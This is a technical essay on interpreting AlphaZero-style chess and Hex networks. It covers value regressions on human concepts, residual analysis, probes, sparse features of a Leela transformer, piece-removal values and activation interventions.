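Here v̄ is the average value over the same positions. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the model does no better than always predicting the average. On new positions, R² can be negative. The mean absolute error is on the same scale as v, so an error of 0.10 is a tenth of the distance between a draw and a win.

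R² and the mean absolute error can each mislead on their own. R² depends on how much v varies across the sampled positions. If the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.3, R² is 0.75 in a sample where v has a standard deviation of 0.6, but only 0.44 where it has one of 0.4. If an early checkpoint gives nearly every position a value close to zero, even a useless model will have a small mean absolute error. An analyst should therefore compare that error with the error of the best constant prediction, which is the median of v.

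McGrath and colleagues tested each value regression on 30,000 held-out positions, but their preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, gives neither an R² nor an average error for these regressions. The text of the journal article also omits both figures, so the study leaves unclear how well the concepts explain AlphaZero's value output, v. Both versions report fit only for the probes. From 64,000 training steps onwards, for example, a probe of the activations after ten layers predicts Stockfish 8's total score with an R² above 0.75. The activations therefore contain most of the information in Stockfish's score, but Stockfish's terms could still explain little of v.

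Narrow confidence intervals for the weights don't settle it, because a weight can be precise in a model that predicts badly. In a linear model with uncorrelated concepts, the standard error of a weight is roughly

standard deviation of the residuals / (standard deviation of the concept × √N)

where N is the number of positions. Take a standardised concept with a weight of 0.10 and a v with a standard deviation of 0.5. The concept explains 0.10² / 0.5² = 4% of the variance, so the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.49. With 100,000 positions, the standard error is about 0.0015, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.097 to 0.103. New samples would give almost the same weight every time, and the model would still miss 96% of the variance.

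### Dividing up the residual

The unexplained part can have several causes: concepts that interact, weights that change with the stage of the game, tactics that are about to happen, concepts missing from the list, and peculiarities of the network. An analyst can start separating them by training a more flexible model, such as a set of decision trees or a small neural network, on the same concepts. If it predicts held-out positions much better than the weighted sum does, the concepts contain information that a weighted sum can't capture. If it does no better, the analyst probably needs different concepts.

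A knight in the centre can attack eight squares and a knight in the corner only two, but a regression on piece counts gives both the same weight. The analyst could count central knights separately, or add interaction terms, which multiply concepts together so that one can change the effect of another.

Some products work badly, however. Each concept is a difference between the players, so exchanging their positions reverses its sign, and it should roughly reverse the sign of v as well. A product of two differences keeps its sign. If the player to move leads by 1 in both material and king safety, the product is 1, and if that player trails by 1 in both, the product is also 1. A positive weight on it would then raise the prediction for both positions. It is better to multiply a difference by something both players share, such as whether the queens are still on the board, or to compute a product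 for each player and subtract:

(own attackers × own queens) − (opponent's attackers × opponent's queens)

To let the weights change during the game, the analyst can replace each weight w with w + m × u, where m is Stockfish's measure of how full the board is and u is a second fitted weight. Fitting separate models for the opening, middlegame and endgame also lets the weights change, and it requires fewer assumptions. Piece counts are not phase-weighted, but the six terms in the AlphaZero regression already are, so for those terms u would show only where the network's weighting of the phases differs from Stockfish's.

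The average residual in each phase is a poor test of whether the model's weights suit that phase. Suppose mobility should have a weight of 0.30 in the middlegame and 0.10 in the endgame, but the model gives it 0.20 throughout. In the middlegame, the model will underrate players with better mobility and overrate those with worse mobility, and these errors can average to zero. A plot of the residuals against mobility, with one line for each phase, would show the problem.

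The network's value may already reflect an imminent tactic, such as a capture, that the concepts don't measure. To test this, the analyst can run a quiescence search from each position and add a concept for how much pending captures change Stockfish's score. If this concept greatly improves the fit, much of the residual came from look-ahead. Several of the 116 concepts that McGrath and colleagues wrote would help too, since they cover forks, pins, possible queen captures and threats of mate. One records whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. Probes recover it with increasing accuracy through the layers of the trained AlphaZero network, so the network's activations contain information about some consequences of the opponent's next move.

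Some of the unexplained variance can come from peculiarities of the individual network. Two networks trained from different random starting points will disagree about some positions. If their evaluations have a correlation of 0.94, and their peculiarities are independent and equally large, those peculiarities make up 6% of the variance in each. A concept that describes only the position should not be expected to explain this part for both networks.

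The networks could also share a mistake, which a long search can help detect in positions with large residuals. If the search value is close to the regression's prediction and far from the network's evaluation v, the network has probably misjudged the position. If the search value is close to v, the regression is probably missing something that affects the position's value.

With invented figures, the whole comparison might look like this:

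| Model | Held-out R² | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the six terms | 0.55 | |
| Weights that change with the phase | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Flexible model of the six terms and the phase | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| Flexible model with tactical concepts added | 0.78 | 0.12 |

If 6% of the variance is specific to the network, missing concepts could explain at most the remaining 16%. Some of that 16% may instead come from shared mistakes or patterns the flexible model failed to learn. The gains also depend on the order of the steps, because the causes overlap. For instance, a flexible model might detect some pending exchanges from an unusual combination of material and threats before anyone adds a tactical concept.

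### The outliers in a probe for Stockfish's score

Individual residuals can also show what a model misses. McGrath and colleagues examined the largest ones from a probe that predicted Stockfish 8's total score from AlphaZero's tenth block after a million training steps. They chose this block because the probe was accurate there. They squared the difference between Stockfish's score and the prediction for each of 30,000 test positions, then looked at those above the 99.95th percentile, about 15 positions.

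In 12 of these outliers, the probe's prediction favoured White more than Stockfish's score did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. The preprint says White could often do so without an exchange, while the journal article describes the captures as recaptures within an exchange.

Halfway through an exchange of queens, White may be a queen down but able to recapture. A probe that reads the activations of AlphaZero's network then gives White a better score than Stockfish's static evaluation does. A possible explanation is that the static evaluation counts the missing queen and can leave the recapture to the search, while AlphaZero's network has to include some look-ahead in its own evaluation.

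Another possibility is that the probe handles extreme scores badly. A lasso penalty pulls predictions towards the average, so the probe will tend to overrate White in positions that Stockfish scores as terrible for White. The preprint contains some evidence against this. McGrath and colleagues mapped the activations using t-SNE, which places similar items close together. The outliers clustered on the map, but many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained no outliers. A stricter test would compare each outlier with positions that have the same Stockfish score but no available queen capture.

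McGrath and colleagues probably didn't find this pattern through a long search for a good example, because it came from the first combination of concept, layer and checkpoint they tried, and they did not adjust the cutoff. But we can learn little from the 12 positions about the rest of the probe's errors, or about the roughly three outliers in the other direction.

They show where Stockfish's score differs from what a linear formula can compute from the network. They are also not residuals of the value regression, which would show where human concepts fail to account for the network's value.

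### The same analysis for the value regression

To examine the value regression, an analyst would compute v − v̂ for positions that the fit did not use. Keeping the sign would separate the positions that the regression underrates from those it overrates, which may have little in common. A larger sample would also help, since a million positions would leave 500 outliers above the 99.95th percentile.

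The analyst should then compare each outlier with ordinary positions that have nearly the same prediction but a small residual. The predictions should match because they limit the possible residuals. Since v can't exceed 1, a position with a prediction of 0.9 can have a residual no higher than 0.1 but almost as low as −1.9. If a queen capture is available in 80% of the outliers and 2% of the positions matched to them, it is a strong candidate for a missing concept. With more than a hundred concepts to compare, some differences will arise by chance, so the analyst should add each candidate to the regression and check that it improves the fit on fresh positions.

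Positions in the middle of a queen exchange would probably be among the outliers too. If the player to move is a queen down but can recapture, a model based on piece counts might predict −0.9 while the network gives a value near 0. The analyst can add a concept for pending captures, refit the model, and look at the next set of outliers, which may be less obvious.

The positions with the largest residuals reveal kinds of error, but they may account for little of the total. If the root-mean-square residual is 0.3 and 0.05% of positions have residuals of 0.9, those positions contribute only 0.0005 × (0.9/0.3)² = 0.45% of the squared error. To study the rest, the analyst could fit a small decision tree that predicts each position's residual from the 116 custom concepts.

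### Concepts extracted from AlphaZero's search

All these checks rely on concepts that people have already written down, and some evidence suggests that such lists are incomplete. In the journal article, McGrath and colleagues observe that the accuracy of many probes stops rising after about the tenth of AlphaZero's 20 blocks. They infer that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside their set of concepts. They also split each block's activations into 36 recurring patterns without labels. One pattern in the third block counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, but most patterns in later blocks remain unexplained.

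The method in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* uses the search to find new concepts. Schut and colleagues collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search chose with inferior lines. They then looked for a direction d in the network's activations that separated them:

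make |d₁| + |d₂| + … small, while d · z(chosen line) ≥ d · z(inferior line) at each depth

Here z is the vector of activations from one layer. Minimising the sum of absolute values favours directions with few nonzero entries. For plans that avoid something harmful, the inequality is reversed. This method produced many candidates, which Schut and colleagues filtered in two ways.

They first tested whether each concept was teachable. For the student, they chose an earlier checkpoint that agreed with the final network's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students learned more from the concept positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

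The other filter tested for novelty by reconstructing each direction from patterns in AlphaZero's games and from patterns in human games. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction for every number of patterns they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

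| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small, since these rises and falls would give a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts.

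No comparison group studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the grandmasters may have learned to expect unusual moves in general. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

A value regression might miss some of what one of the concepts describes. In an example of that concept, White moves a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakens Black's king, then gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. A model based on piece counts would rate the resulting position as bad for White. Stockfish's king safety term would capture some of the compensation, but perhaps not its long-term value.

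The study does not measure how much the new concepts contribute to the value output. AlphaZero's values help decide which lines count as inferior, but the teaching tests measure agreement on moves. To connect a concept to v, an analyst could compute d · z for each position, add it to the value regression as a predictor, and check whether the fit on held-out positions improves. Many of the directions come from the last block before the heads, where even an arbitrary direction may help predict v, so the improvement would be informative only if it exceeded the improvement from random directions with the same number of nonzero entries.

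### Sparse features of a chess transformer

Researchers can also start the search for missing concepts from the network's computations, without comparing lines of play. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* with BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network. BT4 has 15 layers and represents each square of the board with 1,024 numbers. In every layer, an attention module moves information between squares, and another module, the MLP, processes each square separately.

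Lin and colleagues trained a simpler substitute for each module. For an MLP with input x, the substitute computes

a = the 30 largest entries of (E·x + e), with the rest set to zero

ŷ = D·a + g

Training chooses the matrices E and D and the vectors e and g so that ŷ is close to the module's real output. Each of the 16,384 entries of a is a feature. At most 30 are active on a square, which makes each one more likely to have a recognisable meaning. The substitutes for attention have the same number of features and also show which squares the information came from. Together, the two kinds of substitute have 491,520 features across 15 layers.

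Three chess players rated how consistently features responded to the same kind of situation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The MLP features averaged 4.15 and the attention features 3.73, compared with 2.05 for the network's original neurons. Lin and colleagues also wrote rules for 21 selected features and checked them against the positions where each feature was active. These are five of them:

| Where the feature should be active | Precision | Recall |
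|---|---|---|
| On the opponent's knights | 100% | 100% |
| On pieces that the player's pawns can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| On the player's own rook or queen, if a check will win it | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| On every square, if the network's value is above 0.8 | 89.9% | 41.6% |
| On every square, if the network's value is below −0.8 | 83.1% | 77.7% |

Precision is the share of active squares that fit the rule, and recall is the share of squares fitting the rule where the feature is active. Low recall can mean that a feature responds to something narrower than its description. The selected features were ones people could interpret, so these figures don't show how many of the other features have a clear meaning.

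Lin and colleagues tested what features do by changing the features' strength and measuring the effect on the network's move probabilities. In one position, White could checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8%. Switching off a feature that detected White's pawn on g2 raised the probability to 90.6%, and removing the pawn itself raised it to 91.7%. They concluded that the network was giving too much weight to defence. The example also shows that a network's output can depend heavily on an interaction that a count of pawns would miss.

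These experiments explain move choices, not the value output. The last two features in the table follow the value, but using them as concepts in a value regression would be circular, because they activate when v is very high or very low. Features from earlier layers would be more informative. An analyst could sum each feature's activity over the 64 squares, use a lasso penalty to select the features that best predict the residual v − v̂, and examine the positions where those features are most active. Switching them off and recording the change in v would test whether they affect the value.

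The substitutes explain more than 60% of the variance in each module's output, but not all of it, so some of what determines the value may lie in the variance that the features don't capture.

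## Testing whether the network uses what the weights suggest

A value regression can give mobility a large weight even if the network never computes mobility. The network might instead reward rooks on open files, which tend to have many squares to move to. As McGrath and colleagues explain in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, testing on new positions does not rule this out, because whatever correlates with a concept in the fitting positions usually correlates with it in the test positions too.

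The opposite can also happen, with a concept that the network uses getting a weight near zero. Suppose that an extra pawn matters more once the queens have left the board:

sum = 0.30 × (pawn difference) + 0.10 × (pawn difference) × (1 if the queens are off)

A pawn is worth a third more when there are no queens on the board. But the absence of queens helps the player who is ahead and hurts the player who is behind. These effects cancel across a balanced sample, so the regression weight for the absence of queens alone is near zero.

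A concept can also be an intermediate step in the network's calculation. Probes can recover imbalance from AlphaZero's early layers, but their accuracy drops sharply in later layers, and the same happens with threats. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers use this information and then discard it or store it in a non-linear form. Imbalance could therefore influence the value output, v, even though its weight in the value regression is near zero.

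To find out whether the network uses a concept, an analyst has to change the concept and see whether v changes. The analyst can either edit the position or edit the network's activations while it evaluates the original position.

### Changing the position

An analyst can edit the position without a theory of how the network works inside, but almost any edit changes several concepts at once. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that is pinned to its king, so that moving the queen would expose the king to check. To find out how much v depends on whether the queen can be captured, the analyst would need a second position in which it can't be captured and everything else is the same.

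No such position exists. Moving the queen off the line leaves its king in check, which is illegal if it is the attacker's turn. Removing the attacking piece changes the material, and placing another piece in front of the queen changes material or mobility. McGrath and colleagues regard a generative model as the best available solution to this general kind of problem. It would produce realistic inputs in which one concept has a chosen value, but even it couldn't separate concepts that the rules of chess link.

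A more modest approach is to try many small edits to a position and keep the cleanest. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, a study of a Leela Chess Zero network, edited chess puzzles by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept only edits that made the correct move much less likely under Leela's policy while hardly affecting a weaker network, which excluded edits with obvious effects. For a value regression, an analyst could keep the edits that change one concept a lot and the others very little.

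Edited positions also lack the history that AlphaZero and Leela take as input, because no legal move leads from the previous position to the edited board. The Leela researchers repeated their experiment with the current position copied into every history slot, and again with a version of the network that ignores history. Both gave similar results.

### Removing one piece at a time

The simplest edit is to take a piece off the board. In *PAWN*, researchers at Arizona State University did this for positions from 7,656 classical games that grandmasters played in 2023. They defined the value of a piece as

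piece value = E(position) − E(position without the piece)

where E is the evaluation that Stockfish 17 gives after a search to depth 20. They computed 12.26 million of these values from about 534,000 positions. The medians, averaged over White and Black, are:

| Piece | Median change in centipawns | Relative to a pawn |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 154 | 1 |
| Knight | 505 | 3.29 |
| Bishop | 543 | 3.54 |
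| Rook | 579 | 3.77 |
| Queen | 790 | 5.14 |

The kings are missing because a position without a king is illegal. About 1% of the other values are missing too, some of them because of pins. In one position with White to move, a black rook on g6 shields the king on h7 from a white piece on e4. Without the rook, White could capture the king.

The knight and bishop come out close to their values in regressions on game results, but the rook and queen come out lower than the 4.6 to 5.6 pawns and 9.5 to 9.8 pawns those regressions give. The researchers suggest that Stockfish's evaluation flattens once a side is losing. Losing a pawn in a level position already puts a player in serious trouble, and losing a knight probably loses the game, so losing a queen instead can't make the expected result much worse. A regression with a tanh link allows for this flattening, but a plain difference between two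 scores does not.

They attribute the flattening to a change in Stockfish 15.1, which tied the scale to winning chances. The conversion itself is probably not the cause, because it divides every internal score by nearly the same number, and a constant divisor cancels when the queen's value is divided by the pawn's. NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) prints the old coefficients and records a later recalibration in which 78 centipawns on the old scale become roughly 100 on the new one. The divisor depends slightly on how much material is on the board, but with the old coefficients it always stays between about 381 and 388, so removing a queen would change it by less than 2%.

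Those coefficients are from a version newer than Stockfish 17. If the divisor was just as steady in version 17, any flattening must already be in the internal score, which comes from the neural evaluation and the search. According to Stockfish's FAQ, the neural evaluation is much less tied to material than the old one, which would be consistent with flattening in the internal score.

To test for flattening, an analyst could remove pieces from both sides at once, so that neither side is too far behind. Suppose that White loses a queen and Black loses a bishop and a knight. If the removal values could simply be added up, White would gain from this trade:

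3.29 + 3.54 − 5.14 = +1.69 pawns

With the values that Tomašev and colleagues estimated from AlphaZero's games, White would lose from it:

3.05 + 3.33 − 9.5 = −3.12 pawns

If Stockfish usually scores White as clearly worse after the double removal, the low value it gives the queen does not carry over to more balanced positions, which is what the flattening explanation predicts. The analyst could also group the single removals by the original score. Removing a rook should lower its owner's evaluation more when the owner starts well ahead and ends slightly behind than when the owner starts level and ends in a lost position.

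Pending captures may also lower some of the values. If White's queen has just captured Black's and Black can recapture, the search already counts White's queen as lost, so removing it changes the evaluation very little. Leaving out such positions, as Pav did for human games, would show how much they affect the values.

### How much a piece's value depends on the board

*PAWN* mainly aimed to predict removal values without running Stockfish twice for every piece. The simplest predictors were small neural networks that received only a piece's type, colour and square. The best of them had an average error of 78 centipawns on games it had not trained on. Larger networks and additional functions of the square reduced this error by less than 1 centipawn.

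The researchers then added a 512-number summary of the whole board, produced by another network trained to compress and reconstruct positions. The error fell by 16%, to 65 centipawns. On a second dataset, from Magnus Carlsen's games, it fell from 83 to 73.

In two example positions, Black has a bishop on g7, but in one of them White's pawns block its diagonal. The predictor given the whole board valued the blocked bishop at 453 centipawns and the active one at 950. The predictor given only the bishop's square valued both at 539.

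A single weight for the bishop cannot reflect this difference either. But an error of 65 centipawns is large compared with the median pawn value of 154. Part of the error may come from the board summary, which leaves out whose turn it is, and part from overfitting, since the error on the training games was only 53 centipawns.

### What a removal value and a weight measure

A removal value and a regression weight would often differ even if Stockfish's scores did not flatten, because the removal value includes every effect of losing the piece. When a knight is removed, its owner also loses the squares it attacked and perhaps a defender of the king. In a regression with terms for material, mobility and king safety, the material weight gives the effect of more material while the other terms stay fixed.

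Take invented weights of 0.30 for each pawn of material, and 0.20 and 0.25 for each standard deviation of mobility and king safety. Suppose that removing a knight lowers these concepts by 3 pawns, 0.8 standard deviations and 0.4 standard deviations. The weighted sum then changes by

0.30 × (−3) + 0.20 × (−0.8) + 0.25 × (−0.4) = −1.16

Material accounts for only 0.90 of the drop. If the knight had been blocking a friendly rook, removing the knight might have raised mobility, and the total drop could have been less than 0.90.

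The weights in a regression on piece counts alone are somewhat closer to removal values, because they include some of these side effects. But players who are a rook down in real games often have compensation, whereas removing a rook from a position gives its owner none.

This suggests a fairer test of a value regression than comparing its weights with removal values. For each removal, the analyst can compute all the concepts before and after, use the regression to predict v for both positions, and compare the predicted change with the actual one. If the regression predicts well across ordinary positions but badly across removals, its weights probably depend on combinations of concepts that are common in games. The test should use the network's own output, since *PAWN* measures Stockfish's evaluation after a deep search.

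*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* also removes pieces, but averages each piece's effect on the winning probability over many boards that are missing other pieces too. Its values therefore do not measure the effect of removing only that piece from the actual position.

### Changing the activations

For the second kind of test, McGrath and colleagues propose changing the activations from which a probe can read a concept, such as whether the queen can be captured, and seeing what changes in later layers. This tests whether the network uses the information, and the analyst does not need to construct a second board position.

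For a probe ĉ = w·z + b, the smallest change to the activations z that raises the prediction by an amount Δ is

z′ = z + Δ × w / (w·w)

The network then continues its calculation from z′, and the analyst records the new v. Suppose mobility has a weight of 0.20 in the value regression and the weighted sum for the position is 0.45. Raising mobility by one standard deviation should raise the sum to 0.65 and the predicted value from 0.42 to 0.57. If v rises by a similar amount, and random changes of the same size have little effect, the later layers probably use the information that the probe detected.

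If v does not change, the network might still use mobility. The probe's lasso penalty may give zero weight to other activations that contain the same information, and the network could get mobility from those.

A large change in v can mislead too, because the altered activations may be unlike any that a real position produces. McGrath and colleagues warn that the later layers could then produce incoherent results. In the pinned-queen example, an analyst could alter the activations to indicate that the queen is safe but leave those for the pin and the king unchanged. The network would then receive a combination that no legal position can produce.

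Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied this problem mathematically and in language models. Their simplest example has two activations, which natural inputs always place inside a circle of radius r. If a test takes the first activation from a natural point at (r, 0) and the second from one at (0, r), the result is (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

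√(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41r

Each number is normal on its own, but the combination lies well outside the circle. Grant and colleagues also found that three common methods of changing activations all produced activations that differed from natural ones.

The unnatural part δ of a change is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and Wδ = 0, that layer's output is the same with or without δ. In more serious cases, the change activates a pathway that natural inputs never use. The output may then move in the direction the analyst expected, but for a reason unrelated to the network's normal behaviour. The change may also affect behaviour in situations the test doesn't cover.

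Grant and colleagues partly addressed this by training one of these methods with an added penalty for unnatural activations. In a seven-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made the altered activations more natural without reducing the accuracy of the test.

The analyst can first check that the changed activations stay between 0 and 15, because each AlphaZero block limits its activations to that range and any value outside it is certainly unnatural. A change within the range can still produce a combination of activations that is impossible, so the analyst should also compare z′ with the activations from a large set of real positions. Small changes are safer than large ones, and if v responds smoothly as the change grows, a hidden pathway is a less likely explanation.

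### Safety and threats in Leela's layers

The study of Leela's layers tested Stockfish concepts by changing activations, but it measured their effect on move choices. Its network has 15 layers. To see which moves the network would prefer after a given layer, the researchers switched off the contributions of all later layers and passed the result to the policy head. For each layer and each of Stockfish 8's concepts, they then computed

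concept preference = sum over legal moves of (probability of the move) × (change in the concept after the move)

A layer has a positive preference for king safety if it favours moves that make the player's own king safer. Across 10,000 positions from games between computers, the early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats or exposed the opponent's king. The late layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

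This shift sometimes leads to mistakes. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer ranked the correct move first, but the final output ranked another move, often a quieter one, above it. To test whether caution was responsible, the researchers calculated which direction of change in a layer's activations would most increase the final preference for a concept, then pushed the activations in that direction or the opposite one.

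The largest improvement came from a change just before the last layer that made the policy put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. The share of 10,000 puzzles that the network solved rose from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The change corrected the network's answer on 519 puzzles and made it wrong on 129. On a separate set of puzzles where the network had dropped the correct move, the change recovered that move in 71.7% of cases. Changes along random directions helped much less.

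These results show that the direction affects Leela's choice of moves, but they are weaker evidence that the network computes anything like Stockfish's threats score. In 98.3% of the puzzles with a dropped solution, the correct move is a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so any push towards forcing moves should help. The researchers checked this and found that concepts more closely tied to particular types of move tended to work better. But three of the four concepts about threats and king safety worked clearly better than this pattern predicted.

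The experiment is weak evidence about the weights in a value regression, because the preferences come from the policy head, and a network can prefer moves that reduce threats without giving threats a large weight in its value. The two heads also disagreed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* reports that in 97.0% of the puzzles with a dropped solution, the value head rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move that the policy preferred.

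Before the correct move was played, however, the value head underrated the position too, giving the player to move an average winning chance of 21.6%, compared with 75.6% afterwards. The 21.6% is close to 23.0%, the average of the winning chances after every legal move, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The value of a position therefore roughly matches the moves that the policy favours, so if the policy is too cautious, the value head could also underrate positions that call for a sacrifice.

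The same method could test the value output directly. An analyst could shift the activations against the preference for reducing threats, record Leela's value for each position, and refit the six-term regression. If the weight on threats fell while the other weights stayed about the same, that would show that the value head depends on something close to that concept. If all six weights changed together, the shift would probably have changed the scale of the output or damaged the calculation more generally.

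## Applying the procedure to Hex

Value regression needs concepts that a program can compute and a network that outputs a value, so it isn't limited to chess. Hex is a useful second case because hardly any chess concept applies to it. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing one stone on a rhombus-shaped board of hexagonal cells, traditionally 11×11. Black tries to connect two opposite sides with a chain of black stones, and White tries to connect the other two with white stones. Players never move or capture stones. A full board always contains a winning chain for one player, so draws are impossible.

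Hex has no draws, so a value v between −1 and 1 converts to a chance of winning of (1 + v)/2. A value of 0.5 always means a 75% chance of winning, whereas in chess it could also mean a 50% chance of winning and a 50% chance of drawing.

Material is uninformative in Hex because the difference in stones depends only on whose turn it is. Black moves first, so the players have equal numbers of stones on Black's turn, and Black has one more on White's. Mobility is also uninformative, since either player can move to any empty cell. Ludii, a system that describes and plays many board games, includes the number of legal moves among its heuristics for Hex but gives it "very low importance". Useful concepts for Hex must describe how close each player is to connecting.

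### Bridges, edge templates and ladders

The simplest such concept is the bridge, two stones of one colour that don't touch but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent plays in one of these cells, the owner connects the stones by playing in the other.

Anshelevich (2001), in *A hierarchical approach to computer Hex*, generalised this idea for Hexy, the program that won the Hex gold medal at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. A virtual connection is a link that a player can complete even if the opponent moves first. A semi-connection is a link that the player can complete only by moving first. The empty cells needed for a link are its carrier. Hexy builds large connections from small ones with two rules:

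- Two virtual connections that meet at one of the player's own stones form a longer virtual connection, provided that their carriers don't overlap.
- Several semi-connections between the same two ends form a virtual connection, provided that no cell belongs to all of their carriers.

A bridge follows from the second rule because each of its two empty cells provides a semi-connection and the opponent can't occupy both in one move. Counting bridges needs care because of the first rule. If two bridges share an empty cell, the opponent can play there and threaten both at once, so the owner may be able to save only one.

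An edge template is a virtual connection between a stone and a side of the board. A stone on the second row needs only the two empty cells below it. In Anshelevich's example for a stone on the fourth row, the carrier has 19 cells, and completing the connection against an opponent who tries to block it can take ten plies.

A ladder arises when one player keeps threatening to reach a side and the other keeps blocking. For example, Black extends a chain along the second row and White answers each move on the first row, forming two parallel lines of stones. Black connects if the ladder reaches a suitable black stone farther along, known as a ladder escape. In one of Anshelevich's examples, such a stone secures a connection 14 plies ahead. A concept that describes only the cells around the start of the ladder would leave out the escape stone.

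Hexy's two rules don't find every virtual connection, as Anshelevich shows with a counterexample. A concept based on them therefore measures the connections the program can find, which may be fewer than those on the board.

### Dead and captured cells

A dead cell is an empty cell whose colour, once filled, can't affect who wins. Black has captured a set of cells if Black can answer any white move inside it with a move that makes the white stone useless. A program can fill dead cells with either colour, and captured cells with their owner's colour, without changing who wins under perfect play.

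The two empty cells below a black stone on the second row are an example of captured cells. If White plays in one, Black takes the other. The white stone then has only two neighbours that White could use, and these already touch each other, so a white chain gains nothing by passing through the stone. A program can therefore colour both cells black from the start.

Filling them in changes the measurements. Before the fill, Black seems to need one more stone to reach the side. Afterwards, Black needs none, which is correct because White can't stop the connection.

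### Connection distance

The connection distance is the fewest stones a player would still need to connect their two sides if the opponent stopped moving. To compute it, a program counts each empty cell as 1 and each of the player's stones as 0, excludes the opponent's stones, and finds the path with the lowest total between the two sides.

The shortest path can be misleading if there is only one, because the opponent can block it. Queenbee, a Hex program by Jack van Rijswijck, used a measure called two-distance, which assumes that the opponent will block the best continuation. A cell next to the side has a two-distance of 1. For any other empty cell, the program takes the second-lowest value among its neighbours and adds 1, treating cells that touch the same chain of the player's stones as neighbours. If the two lowest values are 5 and 6, the cell gets 7.

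Adding a cell's two-distances to both of the player's sides gives its potential. The program then compares the lowest potential each player has anywhere on the board and breaks ties by how many cells reach it. Benzene's *TwoDistance Evaluation Function*, the documentation for a library of Hex code, prints Black's score as

score = scale × (B − W) + (number of cells at B − number of cells at W)

where B and W are the lowest black and white potentials. The first sign looks wrong, because a low potential is good for Black and this formula rewards a high one. An analyst who uses such code should check the sign on a few simple positions. For a regression, it would also be better to enter the two differences as separate concepts, so that the data determine the scale factor.

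### Electrical resistance

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built an early Hex machine that treated the board as an electrical field. Anshelevich developed the idea into an evaluation function that represents each position as two circuits, one per player. In Black's circuit, an empty cell has a resistance of 1, a black stone has 0, and a white stone has infinite resistance. The link between two neighbouring cells has the sum of their resistances. The program applies a voltage between Black's two sides, solves the equations for the current, and obtains the total resistance R_B. It does the same for White and computes

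E = log(R_B / R_W)

A low value favours Black, whose sides are then better connected.

Resistance takes every path into account, not only the shortest. Suppose a player has one path across the board with four empty cells. Each empty cell contributes to two links, so the path has a resistance of 8. With three separate paths of the same length, the connection distance is still 4, but the resistance falls to 8/3 ≈ 2.67. If the opponent's resistance is 5, the logarithm of the ratio of the opponent's resistance to the player's rises from −0.47 to 0.63, changing a deficit into an advantage.

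Anshelevich preferred resistance to shortest distance for this reason but considered the choice less important than adding virtual connections to the circuit as extra links. A version of Hexy that searched three plies ahead and used many virtual connections won at least eight games out of ten against one that searched six plies ahead and used only neighbouring cells. This result concerns playing strength, but it suggests that a regression with only plain distances could miss much of what decides a Hex game.

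### Probes and behavioural tests on a 9×9 board

The main study of concepts in an AlphaZero-style Hex network is *Evaluation beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022). The researchers examined nine concepts in 21 checkpoints of agents that Andy Jones had trained on a 9×9 board. For each concept, they trained probes on 2,500 boards to recognise it from the network's activations. They also built behavioural tests of 100 boards each to check whether an agent uses a concept correctly in its moves.

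A probe might succeed because it is flexible enough to separate almost any two sets of boards. As a control, Lovering and colleagues repeated the probing on scrambled boards, where the stones no longer form the patterns that matter in Hex. Only accuracy above the control's is evidence that the network represents the concept.

Concepts about short-term play near the end of the game were clearest in the final layers, while concepts about long-term planning were clearest in the middle layers.

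Lovering and colleagues also found that the search used concepts before the network had learned to encode them. This is plausible for a bridge, because a search that looks two plies ahead can find the reply that saves it even if the network has no representation of bridges. Training then adjusts the policy head to favour the moves that the search chose, which could teach the network the pattern. The length of the delay is uncertain because a pass rate and a probe's accuracy are different measures. With 100 boards, a pass rate near 50% also has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

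*Where, when & which concepts does AlphaZero learn?* is a workshop version of the study, written by Forde and colleagues. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this version as an unpublished manuscript from 2023.

The study predicts concepts from activations and does not use the value output, so it provides no concept weights like those for chess. No published study seems to have regressed a Hex network's value on human concepts. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) examined a network for 19×19 Hex through its attention maps, which show the cells a layer draws information from. One map highlighted the black stones needed for a winning chain but not the irrelevant ones, and another highlighted virtual connections. These two selected examples don't show how much either pattern affects the network's value.

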